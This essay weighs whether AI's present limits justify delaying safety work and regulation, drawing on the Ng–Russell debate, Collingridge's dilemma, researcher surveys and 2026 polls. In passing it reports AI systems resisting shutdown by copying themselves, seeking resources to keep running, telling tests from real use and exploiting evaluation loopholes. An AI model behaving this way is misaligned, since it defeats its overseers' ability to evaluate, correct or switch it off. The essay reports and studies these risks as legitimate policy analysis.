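# Do the limits of today's AI justify delaying safety work and regulation? Public views, expert views and the evidence

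## The argument for waiting and the terms of the dispute

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about when work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) should begin. Some harms are already happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that over 100 experts helped produce, documents criminals using AI systems for fraud and blackmail, and state-linked hackers using them in attacks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The disagreement is mostly about harms that nobody has yet seen, such as a novice building a biological weapon with an AI system's help, or a system acting outside anyone's control with no clear way for people to regain it.

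Some people make the deferral argument, which is that present AI systems are too limited, or the evidence of danger too thin, for governments to write rules or researchers to work on possible harms yet. Others favour anticipatory governance, which means building rules, expertise and institutions for a technology before its main effects appear. They also want an early start on AI safety research, which aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable.

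### Four premises

People who argue for waiting seldom spell out every step. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Today's AI systems cannot do the feared thing.
2. Before any system can do it, people will see a clear warning.
3. The warning will come early enough for people to respond.
4. Acting before the warning is costly, or spends effort on the wrong problem.

So action should wait.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so a critic can reject it by rejecting any one of them. Suppose someone agrees that today's systems are harmless, expects a clear warning and thinks early laws would be expensive, but believes a legislature needs longer to act than the warning will allow. The argument gives that person no reason to wait. It gives very little reason to someone who accepts the premises about warnings and timing but thinks acting now would cost almost nothing. Lists of things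 AI cannot do also settle less than they seem to, because they bear only on what systems can do today. If a premise is false, this particular case for delay fails, but that does not show that any particular law is a good one.

The premise that there will be time to respond depends on lead time and warning time. Lead time is the time between starting work on a law, an institution or a research result and having it work. Warning time is the time between the first convincing evidence of a danger and the harm itself. Waiting for the warning is safe only if warning time is at least as long as lead time. If a law takes four years to draft, pass and enforce, and work on it starts with a warning eighteen months before the harm, the law comes into force two and a half years too late. Eighteen months might be plenty for a reporting rule that a ministry can issue in six months.

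Some defenders of waiting argue from probability more than from timing. In *Don't worry about superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence (a machine far beyond human ability in almost every domain). He thinks fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. His argument combines how to respond to the risk and what delay would sacrifice into one judgment, which is only as sound as the confidence that a solution will be found.

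### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known exchange over waiting began with Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview that Robohub (2015) carried on 27 February, Ng explained why he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil. He compared it to combating overpopulation on Mars, where people might be dying of crowding and pollution in some hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." Ng thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He gave the example of machine translation systems, which had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

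Ng repeated the line at least twice, and later retellings tend to lose the differences between the versions. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an answer on the website Quora from his Baidu years, he used it against worry about "evil superintelligence" and added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet. He also wrote that AI was "still very limited" and that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom." By 9 March 2016, when he spoke at a conference in San Francisco, the worry had become "killer robots" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). This time Ng said he did not object to other people starting committees to study the matter, but he did not want to sit on one.

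Ng did not promise a warning in any of the three. His argument rested entirely on the danger being far off, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged that reasoning. His reply to the Mars line appeared in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. Russell wrote that the right time to worry depends on when the problem will occur and also on "how long it will take to prepare and implement a solution." If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how much time they needed. He also thought the Mars comparison was false, since the world already spends enormous sums on making AI more capable. A closer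 comparison, in his view, would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

Russell argues that the latest safe date to start work is the date of the danger minus the time needed to prepare. If deflecting the asteroid takes twenty years, work must begin by 2049. So a danger being far off is never enough on its own to justify waiting, but it does not follow that work must start now. If the danger were three hundred years away, as Ng supposed it might be, and preparation took thirty, several generations could safely leave it alone. Russell's case for starting at once depends on nobody knowing how long preparation will take. The asteroid comparison also makes his case look a little stronger than it is. Astronomers would know the date and roughly the damage, and engineers would know what they had to deflect, whereas Ng's complaint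 was partly that nobody knew how to work on the AI problem productively.

In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, from June 2016, Russell wrote that there were probably decades in which to plan for the danger. That November he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers, found that 67.5% of them put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and treated that as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Russell himself had given that answer in the survey. He and Dafoe objected that, by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore climate change too.

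Both 2016 pieces tell the story of Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows how unreliable an eminent expert's dismissal can be. It is weaker evidence that warnings come too late, because the first atomic bomb was still twelve years away.

### Would people notice in time?

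A defender of waiting can grant Russell's subtraction and answer that people will see the danger coming. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice and then turn the computers off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines remarks like this into what it calls the Checkpoints for Intervention argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and then fail to switch it off. On this argument, people can prevent the disaster because they can step in at each of these points.

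Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence has been built are close to worthless, since it would foresee an attempt to shut it down and could copy itself elsewhere or gain access to weapons by hacking. This argument depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, because an off switch is still a real defence against a system that is merely very good at some things. Their doubts about stopping at the decision to build apply better to weaker systems. Stopping at that point requires developers to recognise a dangerous system before they finish it, yet models have repeatedly shown abilities that nobody predicted. It also requires every developer to hold back, and no AI laboratory paused when an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause. A response therefore takes agreement among competitors as well as time, and an early warning does not produce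 that agreement.

There are more direct reasons to doubt that a warning will be noticed and heeded. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that this good record helped engineers neglect safety warnings. The argument for deferral depends on people being willing to treat such warnings as convincing, and in that case they were not.

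### What exactly would wait

"Act" and "wait" can refer to at least three things, and the argument does not bear on them equally.

The case for waiting is strongest for binding restrictions on developers, such as a ban on releasing certain models. A mistaken restriction can block useful products, and it may target a technology that has since changed. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, reported both worries from a London technology festival. David van Weel, a NATO official, wanted quick regulation but warned that rules based on the AI of 2023 would be obsolete within two years and would probably inhibit innovation. Alex Younger, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, said that laws are often out of date by the time they pass, and feared that overregulated countries would come to depend on China. Slow lawmaking is a reason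 to expect early laws to miss their target, but it is equally a reason to start drafting before the danger is plain. Casper and colleagues, who favour early regulation, concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, argument for postponing restrictions.

Casper and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about institutions and information-gathering. They separate rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers go about it, much as a ban on a food ingredient differs from a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that ignorance about risk is a reason to adopt the second kind now, because it produces the evidence that everyone says is missing. Their fifteen proposals include government institutes that evaluate AI systems, a register of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at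 a given time), incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Measures like these that apply to developers are evidence-seeking rules, which make companies produce or disclose information about risk without restricting what they may build. Casper and colleagues reject the charge that such rules are a slippery slope to heavier ones, answering that any later restriction would happen because the information had persuaded policymakers. They say a badly aimed registration threshold would result in some surplus paperwork, which is believable for a handful of giant companies but less so if the threshold catches small ones.

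Technical safety research restricts nobody. It does use money, computing time and the attention of skilled people, so an objection to starting early has to be that the work would be useless or would crowd out something better. Ng made the first objection. A popular version of the second is that talk of future catastrophe distracts from the harms AI does today, but Swoboda and colleagues found no empirical support for it. Russell's reply is strongest when applied to research, because nobody can schedule a scientific solution the way officials can estimate how long a bill will take.

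A person can give three different answers here without contradiction. Ng came close to doing so in 2016. He would not work on the problem himself and thought policymakers were wasting resources on it, but he did not object to committees studying it.

### Two dilemmas

David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He called it the dilemma of control, and it is now usually known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 anyone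 could have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the damage is easy to measure, but the car is very hard to change because so much else has been built around it.

Each side of the AI dispute can use half of Collingridge's dilemma. Early ignorance of a technology's effects supports the premise that acting soon will misfire, while the later difficulty of changing the technology undermines the premise that there will be time to respond. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, and to keep several technical options open. He did not conclude that they should wait. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct is itself expensive, and that someone who can predict nothing cannot tell how much to spend on it. He responds to the dilemma by arguing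 that prediction is a matter of degree. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was much easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908, and most technologies fall somewhere between full ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. AI seems to fall in that range too, with fraud fairly well understood and loss of control still poorly understood.

The evidence dilemma is a newer, related problem. Bengio and colleagues use the term for policymakers' choice between acting on thin evidence, which risks entrenching measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence, which risks leaving society exposed. The dilemma arises because AI's abilities change quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Collingridge feared that the technology would become too entrenched to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the same concern about bad rules. The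 *International AI Safety Report* recommends no policy, but Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws one from the dilemma. Xavier rejects both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad restrictions based on speculation, and argues that public bodies should act on the best evidence they have, state what they do not know, and decide beforehand which observed abilities or incidents will trigger stricter controls.

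### AI in December 2026

The premise about present limits goes out of date fastest. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The limitations people still cite are mostly uneven performance and unreliability. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of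 tasks that involved writing code to serve its models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a machine can check and open-ended ones. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards.

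## What AI researchers and security specialists say in surveys

Ng and Russell, both well-known researchers, argued in public but did not speak for the field. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed thousands of their colleagues on much the same disagreement. Some respondents read a summary of Russell's argument and then rate how valuable it is to work on the problem today. Their answers are a fairly direct test of support for the deferral argument, at least as it applies to research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. All of them had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

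### Is Russell's problem worth working on today?

The summary describes what researchers call the alignment problem. Designers give a capable system a goal that leaves out something people care about, and the system pursues that goal anyway. Russell adds that such a system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it finish its task. He compares the outcome to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

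Of the 1,322 people who rated the problem's importance in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 13% put it among the most important in the field, 41% called it very important, 32% called it moderately important, and 14% dismissed it. In addition, 57% of respondents said it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI.

Of the respondents, 31% thought the problem more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, 30% thought it less valuable and 39% saw no difference. Grace and colleagues correctly conclude that respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, but this does little to support deferring work on it. Someone who wants the problem left for later should answer "less valuable", and only 30% did. Those who answered "as valuable" rated it equal to problems that AI researchers already work on.

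Most respondents used to think the problem was less valuable to work on than others in the field. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), only about a third thought it at least as valuable. That share was 60% in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and 70% a year later. The table gives the answers in per cent (some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding).

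| Question | Year | Much less | Less | Same | More | Much more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How valuable is work on Russell's problem today, compared with other AI problems? | 2022 | 10 | 30 | 33 | 19 | 8 |
| | 2023 | 8 | 22 | 39 | 22 | 9 |
| How difficult is it, compared with other AI problems? | 2022 | 5 | 9 | 29 | 31 | 26 |
| | 2023 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 36 | 21 |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | 2016 | 5 | 8 | 38 | 35 | 14 |
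| | 2022 | 2 | 9 | 20 | 35 | 33 |
| | 2023 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 36 | 34 |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers became more likely to see work on Russell's problem as timely but, if anything, slightly less alarmed. The share placing the problem among the field's most important fell from 21% to 13%. The average estimate of the chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly for humanity, for instance through human extinction, fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts uses that term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also surveyed authors from six venues in 2023, up from two conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

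### Why 70% wanted more safety research

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. This is compatible with the even split over Russell's problem because the two questions make different comparisons. A respondent can want safety research to get more attention than it already does without thinking that Russell's problem is more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

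The questions also cover different work. AI Impacts' examples of safety research included making models easier to interpret, proving mathematically that software behaves as intended, and policy research. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw an example about reducing bias, but their answers did not differ measurably from the others'. A researcher could want more of this research and still doubt that anyone yet knows how to make progress on Russell's problem. Ng had that doubt, and the 57% who thought the problem unusually hard may have shared some of it.

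It is probably impossible to check how many people held both views, because each person seems to have seen only one of the two questions. The 1,321 people who answered the value question and the 1,329 who answered the priority question add up to exactly the 2,650 who finished the survey.

Neither question required respondents to say what should get less money or talent so that safety research could get more, so the 70% shows general support more than willingness to make that tradeoff. Many researchers also evidently wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress in AI. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% preferred a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

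Some of the answers support waiting. In 2023, 55% of the 671 people who were asked said that worries about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. In 2016, AI Impacts had asked what those misunderstandings were, and 74 people answered. The most common complaint, from 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI with broad human-level ability) is at the current rate of progress. Ten more said that people overestimate what AI can already do, and nine that they underestimate how far it is from handling general, open-ended tasks. The argument for delay rests on these claims about AI's present limits. However, the 2016 sample is tiny and the complaints are ten years old.

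### "Too far away to be worth worrying about"

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was very close to Ng's position, and 42% agreed with it: "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

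In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the figure is 78% in the paper's abstract and 77% in its results). The two shares add up to more than 100%, so if the same people answered both items, at least 19% agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views, because an AI system could help to cause a catastrophe without outdoing the best scientists, for example by helping someone to make a weapon. It is also easier to agree that specialists should be concerned about something than to worry about it oneself. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which inflates both figures.

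| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
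| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed widely from the other groups on the first three statements, as expected given their choice of career. Academics and industry staff were near the middle of the scale on whether AGI is too distant to worry about, so the typical respondent outside safety research was undecided. Respondents disagreed much less about safety work itself. Only 17% thought it often wasted time, and industry staff rejected that idea most firmly. The case for delaying safety research depends on the claim that early safety work does harm, and few respondents accepted that claim.

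The differences between groups are based on very few people. All nine averages that Field reports for the safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them answered. The industry averages are consistent with a group of fourteen. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field was working.

Field mainly wanted to know why experts disagree, and suggested that it is partly because sceptics have not read the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea, also present in Russell's argument, that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) were less likely to share the view implied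 by Eric Schmidt's question about turning the computers off, that a misbehaving AI could always be turned off. Of this group, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

This does not show that ignorance causes the scepticism. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to look up the vocabulary. Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. The texts included an extract from Russell and, for comparison, a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing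 a field, so ignorance could still explain the scepticism, but the result makes it seem less likely that most sceptics would change their minds just from being shown the argument.

### What a "greatest worry" can show

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), social scientists at University College London, suspected that a few powerful voices had given the public a distorted picture of what AI researchers think. In June and July 2024, they surveyed people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive, and they analysed 4,260 responses in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers sorted the 3,718 written answers into about fifty categories.

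Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible disaster caused by advanced AI. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology. They conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

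The 3.4% for existential risk partly reflects how finely the team divided the answers. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, the five categories make up at most 12% of answers, since one answer could be counted in up to three categories. That is slightly more than the largest single category. Other worries also have a larger share when categories are combined, and by the team's own count nearly 25% of answers were about people using AI maliciously, wrongly, too much or uncritically. Worries about how people use AI were therefore still well ahead of worries about AI escaping control, though by a smaller ratio than comparing 10.6% with 3.4% suggests.

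Asking people for their single greatest worry about AI shows what they rank first, but not how seriously they take other risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. A researcher in that 58% could still have told O'Donovan's team that misinformation worried them most, because misinformation is already here. The open question also didn't cover timing, so an answer of job losses doesn't show whether the respondent wants governments to prepare now for other dangers as well.

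General optimism about AI is also a poor guide to whether researchers want precautions, because someone can expect AI to turn out well and still want precautions in case it does not. In the 2024 survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

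Respondents' worries did vary with their beliefs about AGI. Of the 2024 respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%). Much of the disagreement about what deserves attention therefore seems to come from different expectations of what AI will become.

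### The quarrel over method

O'Donovan and colleagues sharply criticise the AI Impacts survey. They say its framing undermines the value of its findings, because it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and asks them to put a probability on human extinction. In their view, this hides the diversity and uncertainty that are normal among scientists and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

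Some of this is fair. Grace and colleagues admit that AI researchers are not trained forecasters and that small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Respondents expected machines to be able to do every job about seventy years later than they expected machines to be able to do every task, although the two events are nearly the same. Their median extinction estimate of 5% is therefore a rough indication of unease and should not be used in a calculation as if it were a measurement.

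The complaint about other ways of thinking is weaker. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme". The criticism of probabilities also does not apply to the answers that matter most here, because the questions about the value of working on Russell's problem and the priority of safety research do not ask for predictions.

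Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that decisions about technology always rest on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are a better basis than whatever an official happens to assume. She also criticises the rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, giving its response rate as 4% against 15% for her own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. They invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 began the survey and 4,260 gave the complete answers used in the analysis. The 7.6% counts everyone who began, while the 4% counts only those who gave complete answers. AI Impacts' 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the closer comparison, and in both surveys most of the people invited did not respond.

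### Regulation and security

There is less evidence on whether researchers think governments should regulate AI, which the questions about Russell's problem and safety research did not cover. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. In the London team's own survey, two thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the world. Only 4% named regulation as their greatest worry, and that figure includes people who feared too much of it, too little or the wrong kind. These results suggest that many researchers accept some regulation, but they do not show whether researchers would support binding limits on what companies may build, where the case for waiting is strongest.

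Both supporters and opponents of delay can cite a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Supporters of delay can take this to mean there is plenty of time, but current approaches can do damage without producing AGI, and a different approach might arrive without much notice. When asked to choose, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

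Security specialists work on dangers that rarely or never happen, so their views are relevant to whether safety work should wait. In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, summarised by Grace and colleagues, specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, but the study had only 59 specialists across the AI, nuclear and biological fields, too few for that difference to be meaningful. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 0.38%, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure.

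These answers don't show whether a 2% risk justifies acting now. Nicholas Agar would presumably consider both 2% and 0.38% small enough to proceed, while someone who cares mostly about the size of the loss would object to proceeding at either level.

AI researchers sound most like security officials on misuse. In the AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents thought the possibility of AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Malicious use was also the most common worry in the London survey. Julian Michael and colleagues ran a smaller poll in 2022 of researchers who publish on language and computing. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems themselves could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

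### Who answered, and when

The table compares the main surveys. AI Impacts ran the oldest in 2016, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran the next in 2019. Zhang's respondents were less worried about extreme outcomes than AI Impacts' respondents were in 2016, 2022 or 2023.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2016 | Authors at two conferences, 167 on this question | Should society prioritise AI safety research more? | 49% more or much more |
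| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 authors at the same two conferences (20% of those invited) | How likely is an extremely bad long-run outcome? | Median 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences (17%) | Should society prioritise AI safety research more? | 68% more or much more |
| Karger and colleagues | 2022 | 88 superforecasters, 59 AI, nuclear and biological specialists | How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100? | Medians 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (AI), 2% (nuclear and biological) |
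| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues (15%) | How valuable is work on Russell's problem today, compared with other AI problems? | 31% more, 39% the same, 30% less |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers (7.6% began, 4.3% analysed) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% existential risk |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 people in machine learning (about 10%) | Is AGI too far away to be worth worrying about? | 42% agree |
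| AI society members | Published 2025 | 475 members | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Pew Research Center | Published 2025 | 1,013 AI experts | Several on AI's effects and governance | Experts, like the public, want more regulation |

Response rates this low raise the risk that the people who answered differ from those who did not. AI Impacts did the most to prevent this. It paid respondents $50, sent at least four reminders and described the subject in its invitations only as the future of AI progress, so that people could not easily join or stay away because of their views on risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the work, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more willing to take part. However, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was still 5% among respondents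 who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which counts against that suspicion.

That check covers the extinction estimates but not the demand for more safety research, which can be checked with a rough calculation. About 10% of respondents said the social effects of such machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, about two thirds of the other respondents must have wanted it too for the total to reach 70%, so the particularly interested group cannot account for the result. The views of the 85% of invited researchers who did not respond are still unknown.

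Field's survey is the most exposed to selection bias. Its respondents included members of an AI safety fellowship and some of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and only 87 of the 111 reached the final third of the questions. That would tend to overstate concern, so it is more striking that 42% thought AGI too distant to worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and surveyed people only in English, and they acknowledge that people who like answering such questions may not be typical. Their survey was about responsibility and social effects, so it might well have attracted people who care more about those subjects than about extinction, although nobody has shown that it did.

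Several of the samples include few people from industry. The share of company researchers in a sample of AI Impacts' respondents was only 61% of their share in a sample of people who did not respond. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Many of the people who know most about what frontier models can do work at the companies that build them, so the surveys probably provide the least information about the best-informed researchers. It is hard to guess which way this skews the results, though in the London survey researchers at firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

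All of these surveys were conducted before 2026, so no respondent had seen that year's advances in automated research and hacking. O'Donovan's paper appeared in March 2026, but its respondents answered almost two years earlier. The answers most likely to be out of date are those about how far off advanced AI is and what limits AI has, such as the 42% in Field's survey and the 76% who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI.

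The last comparable jump in AI's abilities gives mixed evidence of how opinion might have changed since. ChatGPT came out between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, and over that period researchers brought forward their forecast for high-level machine intelligence by thirteen years. The share who thought Russell's problem less valuable to work on than other problems fell from 40% to 30%. But the share wanting more safety research hardly changed, and the average estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome went down. Grace led another round in 2024, also before the events of 2026.

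## What the public says in opinion polls

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it more. Several pollsters found this in 2026, using different samples and questions. They asked about speed, rules and bans, but not about whether to delay safety work and regulation, so their results are only indirect evidence of public views on delay.

### Speed and regulation

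From 24 to 28 September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 27% thought the pace was about right.

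A similar majority supports regulation. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more of it, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris online poll of 2,200 registered voters from 26 to 28 September, 58% said there should be more AI regulations and 66% supported slowing AI development to account for possible risks (HarrisX, *Our Partnerships*).

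Other pollsters got higher and lower figures. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 Americans surveyed in October said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. In March, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats had told Vanderbilt University's pollsters that they favoured regulating it, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Wording probably explains part of the gap, since people can answer "too little" to complain about the government as well as to ask for rules. Opinion may also have shifted between March and October, but Navigator's six-point rise over ten months suggests that the shift was too small to explain the whole gap.

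People can think well of AI and still want it to slow down. In the Harris poll, 55% of voters said AI mostly helps society today. If every voter answered both questions, at least 21% must hold both views. Some AI researchers similarly expect good outcomes and still ask for more safety research.

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the two parties differ less over what to do. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the September poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Yet 61% of Republicans in the Navigator poll wanted more regulation, and 68% of Republicans in the October survey said the government was doing too little.

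### Standards, a ban or nothing

The AI Policy Institute, an American polling and research group, asked people to choose between pairs of policies to try to find out how much more regulation they want, and what they would choose if they couldn't have it. Asking only whether they want more regulation leaves both questions open. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the institute's results from 1,007 likely voters who answered online on 10 and 11 June.

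| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

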